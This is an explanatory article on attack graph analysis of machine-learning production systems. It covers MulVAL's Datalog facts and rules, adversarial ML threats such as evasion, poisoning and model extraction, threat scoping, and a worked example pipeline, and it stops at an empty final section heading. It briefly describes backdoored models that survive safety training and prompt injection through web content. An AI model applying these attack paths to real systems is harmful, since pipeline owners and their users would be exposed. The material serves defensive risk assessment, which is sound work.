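# Attack graph analysis of machine-learning production systems

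## Attack graphs and machine-learning pipelines

An attack graph is a diagram of the ways an attacker, starting from a given position, could combine a system's weaknesses to reach a particular goal. Security teams need this because a list of each machine's flaws doesn't show how they combine. For example, a bug in a public web server that holds nothing of value may look harmless, but it can be serious if the firewall lets that server connect to the company's main database.

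Researchers developed attack graphs for computer networks and more recently applied them to machine-learning (ML) production systems. Such a system comprises the databases, training servers and prediction services that an organisation runs so that a model, such as a fraud detector or malware filter, can keep learning from new data and answering requests. A network attack graph covers the ordinary bugs in the system's servers well enough, but it covers very little of what an attacker can do to the model.

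### From state graphs to logical graphs

The term "attack graph" goes back to Phillips and Swiler in 1998, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). Analysts kept drawing the graphs by hand for years, and one could fill a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) described a toolkit that drew them automatically. It used model checking, which explores the states a system can enter and finds every sequence that breaks a stated requirement, such as "the intruder never gets full control of the database machine".

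In one form of attack graph, each node is a snapshot of the entire network that records the services running on each machine, which machines can reach which, the intruder's level of access on each one, and whether the intrusion alarm has sounded. An edge is a single action, with preconditions that must hold in one snapshot and effects that hold in the next. In one example, the intruder starts on the internet and wants full control of an internal Linux machine that runs a database. The firewall lets the intruder reach only a web server, so every route starts with a bug there. The shortest route continues with a port scan through a badly configured proxy, then a flaw in a chat program, then a local bug that turns an ordinary account into an administrator's. Another route goes through an internal Windows machine. It takes an extra step, but the intruder goes undetected because the alarm system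 does not monitor traffic between the Windows and Linux machines.

Snapshots are detailed, but their number grows very fast. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on securing virtual networks, points out that if an attacker may or may not have each of *k* capabilities, there are 2^k possible snapshots, while a graph that lists each capability once has only *k* capability nodes. Twenty capabilities give 1,048,576 snapshots. Sheyner and Wing's example has only a handful of machines, and adding one more, with a few new actions, brought the graph to 362 states. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, and it took about 15 minutes and produced 10 million edges. Better hardware raises the limit on graph size but does not remove it. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) used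 a university computing cluster on a network of 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, and got 5,859,375 states, 56,640,625 edges and 13.5 gigabytes of output.

Much of a state graph's size comes from recording the order of attack steps. If an attacker can break into machines A and B independently, the graph includes both orders. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) traces the solution to a 2002 paper by Ammann and colleagues, which proposed the monotonicity assumption that no attack step undoes the conditions for another, so an attacker never loses a privilege. Under that assumption, the order of independent steps doesn't matter, so instead of snapshots the graph can list each privilege an attacker could gain once, along with the ways to gain it.

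Ou, Boyer and McQueen named the result a logical attack graph. Each node holds one statement, for instance that the attacker can run code on the web server. The attack rule with the most possible instances is the one for moving from one machine to another. It involves two machines, so in a network of *N* machines the number of derivation steps and the size of the graph grow on the order of *N*². They generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on a Pentium 4 computer with one gigabyte of memory. A list of every distinct route through the graph can still grow exponentially. An earlier version of their tool, which printed routes one at a time, had this problem on a real network of 20 machines.

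Assuming monotonicity leaves out some details of an attack. In Sheyner and Wing's model, the attack on the web server also knocks its web service offline, and the alarm can go off midway. A logical graph omits both details. Ou and colleagues reply that the root cause of nearly every attack lies in the configuration, so an analyst can find it while ignoring such low-level events. That is convincing if the analyst wants to know whether a route exists, but less so if the question is whether anyone would notice the attacker on the way.

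### Facts, rules and a worked attack

The tool that produces these graphs is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, introduced and which is open source. Its input is a text in Datalog, a small logic language with two kinds of sentence. A fact is a statement about the system that the analyst takes as given. A rule is a statement that if certain preconditions hold, the attacker gains a certain privilege; MulVAL's documentation uses the name "interaction rule". Words with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any machine, program or person, and words with a small letter are constants. Here are four facts about a web server, after the example in the MulVAL papers:

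```
located(attacker, internet).
hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80).
networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache).
vulExists(webServer, 'CVE-2002-0392', httpd,
          remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

In words, the attacker is on the internet, and the firewall lets internet traffic reach the web server on port 80 (a port is a numbered entry point for network traffic). A program called httpd listens on that port and runs under the user account "apache". It has a bug that lets an attacker run their own code remotely. "CVE-2002-0392" is the bug's name in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each name includes the year and a serial number, so that scanners, vendors and administrators can all refer to the same flaw.

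MulVAL's standard rule for a remote exploit joins facts like these:

```
execCode(Attacker, Host, User) :-
    networkService(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, User),
    netAccess(Attacker, Host, Protocol, Port),
    vulExists(Host, Bug, Program,
              remoteExploit, privEscalation).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The attacker can run code on a machine with a program's permissions if the program runs there as a network service, the attacker can send traffic to it, and it has a remotely exploitable bug of the required type. MulVAL matches the rule against the facts by setting "Host" to the web server, "Program" to httpd, and "User" to apache. The service and the bug match facts directly. The network access is not among the four facts, but a second rule derives it from the attacker's location and the firewall entry. All three preconditions hold, so MulVAL adds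 the statement that the attacker can run code on the web server as apache.

The rule does not mention any particular bug. In the 2005 design, a scanner on each machine identified the bugs present and a government vulnerability database supplied their effects, so a newly published bug required new facts but no new rules. The complete rule set was 393 lines long. It covered bugs that let an attacker run code or shut down a service, which made up 169 of the 202 Red Hat Linux bugs in the catalogue that Ou and colleagues used. It had no rules for bugs that only leak or alter data, because the database did not specify which data. That omission is tolerable for a web server but serious for a system whose behaviour depends on its data.

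The derived statement can feed further rules. In the 2006 version of the example, the firewall allows the web server to contact a file server, so an attacker who runs code on the web server can reach the file server too. The attacker can then change files on it in two ways, by exploiting a bug in its software or by using an overly permissive file-sharing setting. An employee's workstation loads its programs from those files, so the attacker can replace one with a malicious program and take control of the workstation when someone starts it. Fixing only the file server's bug does not protect the workstation, since the sharing setting remains. Fixing httpd blocks both routes, because both pass through the web server.

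That structure, where some things need all of their causes and others need only one, is what the formal definition captures. A logical attack graph is a tuple $(N_p, N_r, N_d, E, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{G})$:

- $N_p$ is the set of fact nodes, the statements that the analyst supplied.
- $N_r$ is the set of attack-step nodes. Each is one application of a rule, and it is an AND node: it holds only if everything that points to it holds.
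- $N_d$ is the set of privilege nodes, the statements that MulVAL derived. Each is an OR node: one working attack step is enough.
- $E$ is the set of arrows, which run from facts and privileges to attack steps and from attack steps to privileges, and nowhere else.
- $\mathcal{L}$ gives each node its label, and $\mathcal{G}$, one of the privilege nodes, is the attacker's goal.

If $v(x)$ is 1 when node $x$ holds and 0 when it does not, then for an attack step $r$ and a privilege $d$

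$$v(r) = \bigwedge_{c \to r} v(c), \qquad v(d) = \bigvee_{r \to d} v(r).$$

Every fact starts at 1 and every privilege at 0, and a privilege changes to 1 only when an attack step grants it. Two privileges that could each be derived from the other therefore stay at 0 unless an attack step that requires neither grants one of them. An attack path is one chain of attack steps from the attacker's starting point to $\mathcal{G}$. The original papers differ in how they draw the arrows. Ou, Boyer and McQueen point them from a conclusion back to its causes. Bitton, Maman and colleagues, who extended MulVAL to ML systems in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), point them forward, in the direction of the attack, as the list above does.

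A graph of this kind complements the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. The base score describes only the bug, not its surroundings, so it is the same wherever the software runs. (Analysts also use parts of CVSS as rough probabilities when they score a graph, which is a separate step with its own problems.) The surroundings mattered in MulVAL's first real trial, on machines serving about 700 users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations. Three were in the operating system's kernel, and only someone with an account could exploit them. The fourth, in an image library, was open to outsiders, and it was the only one that led to a breach of the security policy. The administrators patched the library and could leave the kernel unpatched, which preserved months of uninterrupted running. Their decision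 was sound only if everybody with an account was trustworthy.

Researchers still use MulVAL. By February 2022, Tayouri and colleagues had found 938 academic publications that mention it, 38 of which add their own rules. *ATAG* (2025), a method for assessing threats to applications built from AI agents, uses MulVAL, and *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), about automated security testing, keeps MulVAL's reasoning engine unchanged.

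### From the data lake to the next model

A researcher who trains a model usually works on one machine. The data is a fixed file, the researcher runs each step's script by hand, and the result is a trained model with a report on its performance. Somebody else turns the model into a service. Bitton and colleagues compare this setup with companies' production pipelines, using Uber's Michelangelo platform and Google's TensorFlow Extended as references. Of the thirteen components in their comparison, the research setup lacks seven: validation of incoming data, tests on live traffic, continuous retraining, performance monitoring, a feature store, a model registry and a prediction service.

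In production, data starts in a data lake, a large store of raw records from across the organisation. An extraction job selects and joins the records the model needs. A validation step checks them for anomalies and for changes in their statistical properties, so that the model does not learn from faulty data. Preparation jobs clean the records and turn them into features, the values a model uses as input (for a card payment, perhaps the number of purchases in the last hour), and a labelling step adds the correct answers, by hand or with software. The features go into the feature store, a database that holds prepared inputs for both training and prediction. One store serves both purposes because a model does badly if its inputs in live use differ from the ones it trained on. Several machines therefore need access to the same database, and at least one of them, the prediction service, is often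 reachable from the internet.

The training server reads from the feature store and writes the trained model to a file. Tests on held-back data compare the new model with a baseline. The file then goes to the model registry, which stores trained models with their versions and settings. Before a full release, an A/B test may send a small share of real traffic to the new model while the old one handles the rest. The model that performs better moves to the prediction service, the server that runs it and answers requests.

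As fraudsters and customers change their habits, a model trained on last year's data gets worse, which practitioners call concept drift. A monitoring component tracks the model's performance and, when it falls, starts a new round of data collection or training. Google's guidance on MLOps, the industry term for running ML systems day to day, describes the same parts. Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut (2021), in *Practitioners guide to MLOps*, list model serving, monitoring, a model registry and a "dataset and feature repository" among the core capabilities, and Google Cloud's *MLOps* calls automatic retraining "continuous training". The Google Cloud guide applies mainly to models that predict or classify; applications built on language models have other components and need their own rules.

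This difference in how the components are connected changes what an intruder can do. To alter training data on the researcher's machine, an intruder has to get onto that machine, and the change has no effect until the researcher runs the next script. In a production pipeline, each handover between components is a network connection with its own permissions, and altered data moves forward automatically. The retraining loop can also be a way in. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for building security into the whole life of an ML system, warns of attackers who shift the data slowly and on purpose. Monitoring that expects drift may well treat such a shift as ordinary drift.

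### Attacks on the model itself

Besides software bugs, ML systems have weaknesses that come from how models learn and predict. Attacks that exploit these weaknesses are called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a standard taxonomy of them (NIST, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive models. For generative models, it adds prompt injection and other attacks. Four families matter most for a pipeline like the one above.

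Evasion means crafting an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong output, for example altering a malicious file until a malware filter passes it. The strongest versions use the model's internal parameters to calculate the change. Others need only query access, which is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. One of these, HopSkipJump, works from the final label alone, without confidence scores.

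In poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. They may want to add a backdoor that lets certain files through, or to ruin the model's overall accuracy. The attacker needs a way to write to the data, and the model has to train on it afterwards, which continuous retraining almost guarantees.

Membership inference is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because models often respond differently to examples they were trained on. If a model was trained on the records of one clinic's patients, finding that a person's record was included may reveal their diagnosis.

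Model extraction means copying a model, either by stealing its file or by querying it many times and training a substitute on the answers. Stealing the file is an ordinary break-in, while the querying can look like heavy but legitimate use.

Bitton and colleagues list eight threats and review 21 techniques for carrying them out. The other four threats are deducing general properties of the training data, reconstructing records from it, causing so many wrong predictions that the system becomes unusable, and sending inputs designed to take so long to process that other users get no service.

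### What network-only models leave out

Bitton and colleagues (journal version in ACM Computing Surveys, 2023) found two gaps in the risk-assessment tools of the time, including MulVAL. One is resolution. MulVAL describes a machine by its installed software, running services, file permissions and network connections, but it can't express what a file is for. Suppose an attacker can change files on the feature store's server. MulVAL can derive this, and if the files are programs that somebody will run, it can derive further steps, as in the workstation example. If the files are a model's training data, the derivation stops there. Yet changing the training data can change the model's decisions, even though the model runs on a different machine that the attacker never accessed. The gap is a single missing relation, stating that a given model learns from a given file. None of the earlier MulVAL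 extensions that Bitton and colleagues reviewed had this relation, although people had extended the tool to cloud systems and household devices.

Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025) report the same kind of gap for software builds in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*. MulVAL could not express that one program is used to build another, so it missed attacks that spread from supplier to customer. In both software builds and machine learning, attacks spread through a dependency that is neither a network connection nor a file permission.

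The other gap is that adversarial attacks do not need a software bug. An attacker who signs up as a customer of a fully patched prediction service can send crafted inputs until one gets a wrong answer. The firewall permits the traffic, the program runs as intended, and the CVE catalogue has no matching entry. MulVAL's remote-exploit rule requires a service, network access to it, and a vulnerability, and here the vulnerability is missing. Datalog makes a closed-world assumption, so it treats any fact that is neither stated nor derivable as false. If the attacker has no other way in, MulVAL finds no path to the goal and returns an empty graph, which an administrator could easily mistake for evidence that the service is secure.

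MulVAL lets an analyst assume a hypothetical bug in any program to see what would follow, but this feature cannot represent an evasion attack. A hypothetical bug in the prediction service would let the attacker run code on the server and from there attack the machines behind it, whereas an evasion attack yields only one wrong prediction. The graph would include many break-ins that evasion cannot cause and still have no node for the wrong prediction.

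Machine-learning security libraries such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox measure how well a model withstands crafted inputs, but they don't account for where the model runs, who can query it or what an attacker must do to reach it. Bitton and colleagues addressed this by adding facts and rules to MulVAL without changing its engine. One of the new facts links each model to its training data.

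## Setting the scope: goals, attackers and the example system

Before writing any facts or rules, an analyst has to decide which harm to look for, where the attacker starts, and what the attacker knows and can reach. MulVAL takes these choices as given. Because of its closed-world assumption, the graph omits, without warning, any route that depends on an ability the analyst forgot to list.

### Choosing the harm

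The goal of a logical attack graph is one privilege node, so the analyst has to phrase the harm as a statement that some rule could derive. "Somebody compromises the fraud model" is too vague. It could mean one wrong answer, a stolen file or an outage, and no single rule ends in all of those. In the extended MulVAL of Bitton and colleagues, a goal looks more like this:

```
evasionAttack(attacker, pipeline1, model1, tampering).
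```

The last term is the kind of damage, which can be tampering (harm to the system's integrity), denial of service (harm to its availability) or information disclosure (harm to privacy). The eight threat categories are more specific versions of these. Evasion and corruption of the model, such as planting a backdoor, are mainly tampering. Flooding the system with wrong predictions and sending inputs that take very long to process are denial of service. The other four disclose information about the training data or the model. The grouping is loose in places. Poisoning that makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs is tampering, but Bitton and colleagues count poisoning that ruins its overall accuracy as denial of service too, because nobody can use the model afterwards.

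A threat usually makes a better goal than an attack technique. For example, an attacker can get a malicious file past a malware filter by altering the file or by poisoning the filter's training data. If the goal node is "a malicious file gets past the filter", both techniques become attack steps that lead to it, and the analyst can compare them. A graph with the goal "the attacker poisons the training data" would leave out altering the file.

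One threat can also be a step towards another. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, staff who attack their own company's systems to test them, targeted an internal model that granted cloud resources automatically. They queried it until they could build a working copy (model extraction), searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the live model approve requests it should have refused. An analyst who treats model extraction only as a final goal could not represent this attack.

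### What the attacker can reach and what they know

Bitton and colleagues distinguish eleven kinds of access, which fall into five groups:

- **The whole pipeline.** The attacker has access to the data, the algorithm, its settings, the model and its outputs.
- **The organisation's data.** This can be the raw records, the prepared training set, its labels, or the data for validating the model.
- **The model.** The attacker can get at the model's file, or at the predictions it produces.
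- **Queries.** The attacker can send inputs and see the answers, either with confidence scores or with the final label alone.
- **Things outside the system.** The attacker has surrogate data, which resembles the training data, or can tamper with what a sensor records, for example by placing an object in front of a camera.

It also matters whether the attacker has read or write access. Someone who can read the training data can train a stand-in model on it or check whether it contains a given person's record. Poisoning the data requires write access.

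The attacker's knowledge is listed separately, in eight kinds. They range from knowing everything about the pipeline to knowing only the task, such as "this service flags suspicious payments". The other six are partial knowledge of either the model (the exact model, its settings, or just the type of algorithm) or the data (the training set, the raw records, or only their statistical properties).

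A list of attacker goals is not enough to set the scope, because attackers can reach the same goal with different access and knowledge. For example, an attacker can extract a model by stealing its file, which requires access to the server that stores it but no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker without that access can copy the model through queries, but needs some general knowledge of the task to choose useful inputs. Access control on the file server stops the theft but not the copying.

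The difference between the two lists is even clearer for evasion. An attacker who works from the model's internal parameters must know the model in full and be able to submit the altered input. HopSkipJump requires query access but only a general idea of the task. If a company deploys a public model unchanged, anyone can download and study it, so restricting access to the company's own copy does not keep the model secret. Bitton and colleagues therefore treat the attacker as knowing the model if the attacker can read its file or the model is public.

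The number of queries an attack needs also matters. HopSkipJump probes the model repeatedly, so a cap on each customer's requests might hinder it. The cap would do little against an attacker with surrogate data, who needs only a handful of queries. Inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task, so this attacker can train a stand-in model, craft an input against it, and send the finished input to the real service.

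### What newer threat lists add

The scheme dates from 2021, so an analyst should check it against lists that have changed since. One is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. Both are matrices in which each column is a tactic, meaning a goal the attacker has at some stage, such as stealing passwords, with the techniques for achieving it listed below.

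ATLAS has grown quickly, from 30 techniques and 13 case studies at its launch in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that many of the additions cover language models and AI agents. An analyst who uses ATLAS should record which release they checked, because later releases may add techniques that their scope doesn't cover.

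The 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK and describe the stages of an ordinary intrusion. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it (for example, by training a stand-in), exist only in ATLAS. ATLAS's main addition to the eight threats is the part of the attack before anyone touches the model. For instance, its entry on moving through a network describes how intruders may head for model registries, notebooks and training pipelines.

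MITRE also grades each ATLAS technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" is the next grade up, and "realized" means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The grades help an analyst who cannot model a hundred techniques choose where to start. But a low grade can reflect how hard a technique is to observe. MITRE grades collecting public models and datasets as realized but reading a company's technical blog as only feasible, probably because reading a blog leaves nothing for an investigator to find. ATLAS entries are prose descriptions without formal preconditions, so an analyst can use them to find threats missing from the scope but still has to write the rules.

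The other list is NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The March 2025 edition was still current in November 2026. Its most important addition for a pipeline is the supply chain. Many organisations now start from a model that somebody else trained and adapt it with their own data. An attacker can publish such a model with a backdoor already in it, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both this adaptation and later safety training. Bitton and colleagues' threat category "model corruption" is broad enough to include this attack, but every poisoning technique they review requires the attacker to write to the victim's training data, whereas an attacker who publishes a backdoored model never connects to the victim's network.

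Training data has the same problem when it comes from the web. Publishers sometimes distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker's starting position is then a website the victim does not control.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe abilities that the 2021 scheme lacks or mentions only as part of access to the whole pipeline. An attacker may control source code, including the open-source libraries that a training job imports. With generative models, the attacker may control a document or web page that the model will read while it works, which is how indirect prompt injection starts. A fourth goal, misuse, is to get around the restrictions that the owner has placed on a model. A backdoor attack needs control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker plants a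 pattern in the training data and then has to present it in the input. An attacker with only write access to the training data can therefore install a backdoor but not use it.

NIST's taxonomy leaves ordinary cyberattacks on the platforms that run AI systems to other taxonomies. It is a good source of attacks on models but gives little help in finding how an attacker could reach them, so an analyst also needs something like ATLAS or MulVAL's standard rules.

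### The example system

Bitton and colleagues demonstrate their extension on a small system with deliberate flaws, which also serves as the worked example in the sections that follow. It has eight components. Two are firewalls. The outer one stands between the internet and a middle zone for machines that outsiders must be able to reach, which network engineers call a DMZ. The inner one stands between that zone and the internal network. The other six are these:

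| Component | Location | Open to | Planted weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Middle zone | The internet | A bug in its Apache software lets a remote attacker run code |
| Prediction service | Middle zone | The internet | Its model is open to evasion and poisoning |
| Feature store | Internal network | Web server, prediction service | SQL injection lets an attacker change stored data |
| Training server | Internal network | No machine outside | None |
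| Model registry | Internal network | No machine outside | None |
| Client application | The internet | Not applicable | An attacker can pose as a legitimate client |

SQL injection is an old type of bug in which a program passes outside text to its database without checking it, so an attacker can hide database commands in the text. It matters here because the feature store holds the training data.

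The training server reads that data and produces a new model every hour to keep up with concept drift. Each new model replaces the one in the prediction service, so bad records affect live predictions within about an hour. Bitton and colleagues leave out A/B testing for simplicity, and none of the eight components validates incoming data. Both omissions make poisoning easier than it would be in a careful company's pipeline.

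The inner firewall admits connections from the web server and the prediction service to the feature store, and blocks everything else. Read strictly, this rule also stops the training server from delivering the new model to the prediction service, but Bitton and colleagues take the hourly delivery as given. An analyst of a real system would have to find out which connection carries the model, because an intruder might be able to use the same one.

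The attacker starts on the internet and controls the client application, so they can send queries as an ordinary customer. They know the model's task and have some surrogate data. Their goal is evasion, meaning a wrong output for an input of their choice. To keep the graph readable, Bitton and colleagues model only this threat and two techniques for achieving it, a label-only evasion attack like HopSkipJump and a poisoning attack prepared on a stand-in model. The graph therefore leaves out other attacks the same customer could try, such as copying the model through queries. Because Bitton and colleagues put the weaknesses in the example system themselves, it can show whether the rules find them but not how common such attack paths are.

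### Attackers and machines left out

The example's attacker starts with no passwords and no help from insiders, but many real attackers have one or the other. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google's threat analysts, who found in November 2026 that even attacks run by AI agents still rely on "using compromised credentials and targeting unpatched systems". According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the same analysts found one server that attackers used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. In another case, an attacker used AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. The activity ran from inside a victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses. A scope limited to attackers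 who arrive from an unknown machine on the internet does not cover this case.

If an engineer at the example company leaves the feature store's password in a public code repository, an attacker can change the training data without SQL injection, and fixing that bug no longer protects the model. The attacker still needs a machine that the inner firewall lets through, so the web server's bug remains useful. An employee who already works on the internal network and can write to the feature store needs neither bug. A vulnerability scan would not detect this, because the employee is using permissions the company gave them. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) keeps a separate catalogue of insider techniques, some as ordinary as zipping files.

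The analyst can fix this with little effort by adding the stolen password or the insider's account as an assumed fact and generating the graph again, once for each starting position. The runs should be kept separate because an insider with broad permissions can reach almost any goal, so a combined graph would make the outsider's routes hard to find.

Another common mistake is to limit the scope to the model and the systems that directly support it. A data science team assessing its own system would probably list the prediction service, training server, registry and feature store, but leave out the company website. In the example, the website's server is the machine with the remotely exploitable bug and a connection to the training data. Without it, the graph would miss the poisoning route but still contain the evasion attack through the prediction service. Because that result looks plausible,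 the omission would be harder to notice than if the graph were empty.

The analyst can set a better boundary by working backwards from the goal. The analyst lists everything that can change the model's behaviour (the training data, the code, the model file and the live inputs), then every account and machine that can write to those, then every machine that can connect to them. In the example, the last step adds the web server, which has no machine-learning role. For a company that adapts a downloaded model, the same procedure leads to the model's publisher. The company cannot scan the publisher's security, so it has to state it as an assumption.

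## Describing the system as facts

After choosing the goal and drawing the boundary, the analyst describes the system to MulVAL as a list of facts. MulVAL's standard vocabulary can describe the company website, but it has no terms for a pipeline's dependencies, such as which file a model is trained on or which table a job writes. Bitton and colleagues add a type of fact for each component an attacker might target. Nearly all of these facts include a machine as well as the component, and the machine connects the pipeline to the ordinary network part of the graph.

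### Models, data and jobs

An algorithm fact has two terms, the path of the training code and the machine that stores it. A model fact has six: the pipeline, the algorithm, the model, the machine that stores the model's file, the training data, and the machine that stores that data. The last two terms link the model to its training data, a link that network-only tools lack.

Raw records, features, labels, training sets and validation sets each get their own type of fact, because an attacker gains something different by changing each one. For example, altering training data changes the model, while altering validation data might let a bad model pass its tests.

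A transformation job computes one data set from another. A job fact names the job and the machine that runs it, then the input data and its machine, then the output data and its machine. These may be three different machines, and an attacker could interfere at any of them. Suppose the feature store is well protected, but a nightly job computes its contents from a poorly protected table of raw records. MulVAL needs the job fact to trace altered records from the table into the feature store.

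Large pipelines run such jobs on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. Users submit jobs through a gateway machine, a master machine assigns the tasks, and worker machines store the data and do the computing. Writing every data set and every job once per worker would be tedious, so Bitton and colleagues let the workers inherit them through a rule. Simplified, the rule for data is:

```
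rawData(Data, Worker) :-
    rawData(Data, Gateway),
    clusterWorker(Worker, Gateway, Master).
```

Under one rule, a data set on the gateway is also on every worker in that gateway's cluster. A second rule does the same for jobs. For a cluster with 50 workers and 20 jobs, the analyst writes 50 worker facts and 20 job facts, and MulVAL derives the 1,000 statements that place each job on each worker. The data rule somewhat overstates an attacker's access, because it gives an attacker who controls any one worker the whole data set, while many clusters split a file into pieces and give each worker only a few.

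Other facts describe monitoring. One records which program checks the model's performance, on which machine and against which data. Two others record which machine starts retraining and which starts a new round of data collection when performance falls. Whoever controls the monitoring server can decide when the model learns from new data, even though the server holds neither the model nor its training data and would look unimportant on a network diagram. An attacker who has already altered the new data can therefore start retraining without waiting for the next scheduled run.

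### The example system in 21 facts

Here is the example system, with simplified versions of the names that Bitton and colleagues use. Lines starting with % are comments.

```
% The attacker
malicious(attacker).
located(attacker, internet).
taskKnowledge(attacker, pipeline1, model1, full).
surrogateDataAccess(attacker, pipeline1, model1, full).

% Connections that the firewalls admit
hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80).
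hacl(internet, predictionHost, tcp, 8080).
hacl(webServer, featureStore, tcp, 3306).
hacl(predictionHost, featureStore, tcp, 3306).

% Programs that listen for connections
networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache).
networkService(predictionHost, modelServer, tcp, 8080, mlUser).
networkService(featureStore, database, tcp, 3306, dbUser).

% Software bugs
vulExists(webServer, apacheBug, httpd,
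          remoteExploit, privEscalation).
vulExists(featureStore, sqlInjection, database,
          remoteExploit, dataModification).

% The pipeline
algorithm(trainScript, trainingServer).
model(pipeline1, trainScript, model1, predictionHost,
      trainSet1, featureStore).
trainingData(pipeline1, model1, trainSet1, featureStore).
predictionService(pipeline1, model1, api1, predictionHost,
                  modelServer, tcp, 8080, decision).
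modelRetrainedContinuously(pipeline1, model1).

% Weaknesses of the model itself
vulModel(pipeline1, trainScript, model1, predictionHost,
         evasionVulnerability).
vulModel(pipeline1, trainScript, model1, predictionHost,
         poisoningVulnerability).
vulModel(pipeline1, trainScript, model1, predictionHost,
         transferabilityVulnerability).
```

The analyst can choose any labels, but the same thing must have the same label in every fact. For example, "trainSet1" appears in both the model fact and the training-data fact, which lets a rule connect the two. The word "decision" in the prediction-service fact means that customers see only the predicted label, without confidence scores. The system retrains every hour regardless of its performance, so one fact covers retraining and no monitoring facts are needed.

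The model fact places the file on the prediction service, which uses it to answer requests. The registry also holds a copy. That copy does not matter for an evasion attack, but an analyst studying model theft would need a second model fact for the registry. Without it, the graph would omit every attack that steals the registry's copy.

The last three facts are unusual because they describe how the model behaves, which ordinary scanners don't examine. An analyst could test for these weaknesses with a library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or assume they exist. Assuming them is the safer default, because if the analyst forgets the evasion fact, MulVAL treats the model as immune to crafted inputs even though no test has shown that it is.

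### Where the facts come from

Nobody should have to type a real company's facts by hand. Different sources supply different parts:

| Facts | Usual source | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, ports, programs | Network scanner | Machines that a firewall hides from the scanner |
| Permitted connections | Firewall and cloud configuration | Settings that somebody changed by hand |
| Software bugs | Vulnerability scanner or software bill of materials | Bugs with no CVE entry |
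| Models, data sets, jobs | Pipeline code, job schedules, model registry | Copies that people make outside the pipeline |
| Accounts and permissions | Cloud and directory settings | Shared or stolen passwords |
| Weaknesses of the model | Robustness tests or assumption | Attack techniques that nobody tried |

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. It can reveal an old library inside a package that a network scanner can examine only from the outside. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data sets, so it can directly provide the link between a model and its training data. The accuracy of both lists depends on how carefully somebody filled them in. Likewise, a registry shows which data a model was trained on only if the training script logged it.

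Comparing two sources is a good way to find a missing fact. In the example, comparing the pipeline metadata with the inner firewall's configuration would show that they conflict over the hourly model delivery. A person would have to resolve that conflict before trusting the graph.

Scanner coverage is the best-studied part of describing a system as facts. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, ran seven scanners on a network of 28 machines that security specialists had set up with various operating systems, services and flaws. The scanners were usable when they had login credentials for the machines, but they did not find every flaw. They were also less accurate on Linux, which most ML servers run, than on Windows. Holm and colleagues concluded that people still had to supplement the scans by hand.

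Scanners did worse in a newer test. In January 2024, Pentest-Tools.com, which sells a scanner, ran seven popular network scanners, mostly with default settings, against 167 environments with known flaws. As the company explains in *Security research*, it measured whether a scanner's database lists a check for the flaw and whether the scanner identifies it. According to DefCamp's *Vulnerability scanners benchmarks 2024* (2024), Nessus, a widely used scanner whose output MulVAL can read, listed checks for 55.09% of the environments and detected the flaw in 18.56%. The company's own scanner came first, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The flaws in 39 of the environments can't be detected remotely, so even a perfect remote scan would have found only 128 of the 167, or 77%. Scans with login credentials should do better.

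Missed bugs matter more in an attack graph than in a list, because a path needs all of its steps. The poisoning path in the example uses two software bugs, one in Apache and one in the feature store. If a scanner finds each bug independently with probability $p$, it finds both with probability $p^2$. The path then appears in 64% of graphs if $p$ is 80%, and in about 3% if $p$ is 18.56%. Independence is a simplification, and here it makes the estimate too high, because SQL injection in a company's own code has no CVE entry. Finding it usually takes a source code analysis tool or a person who tests the application.

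### Flaws in machine-learning platforms

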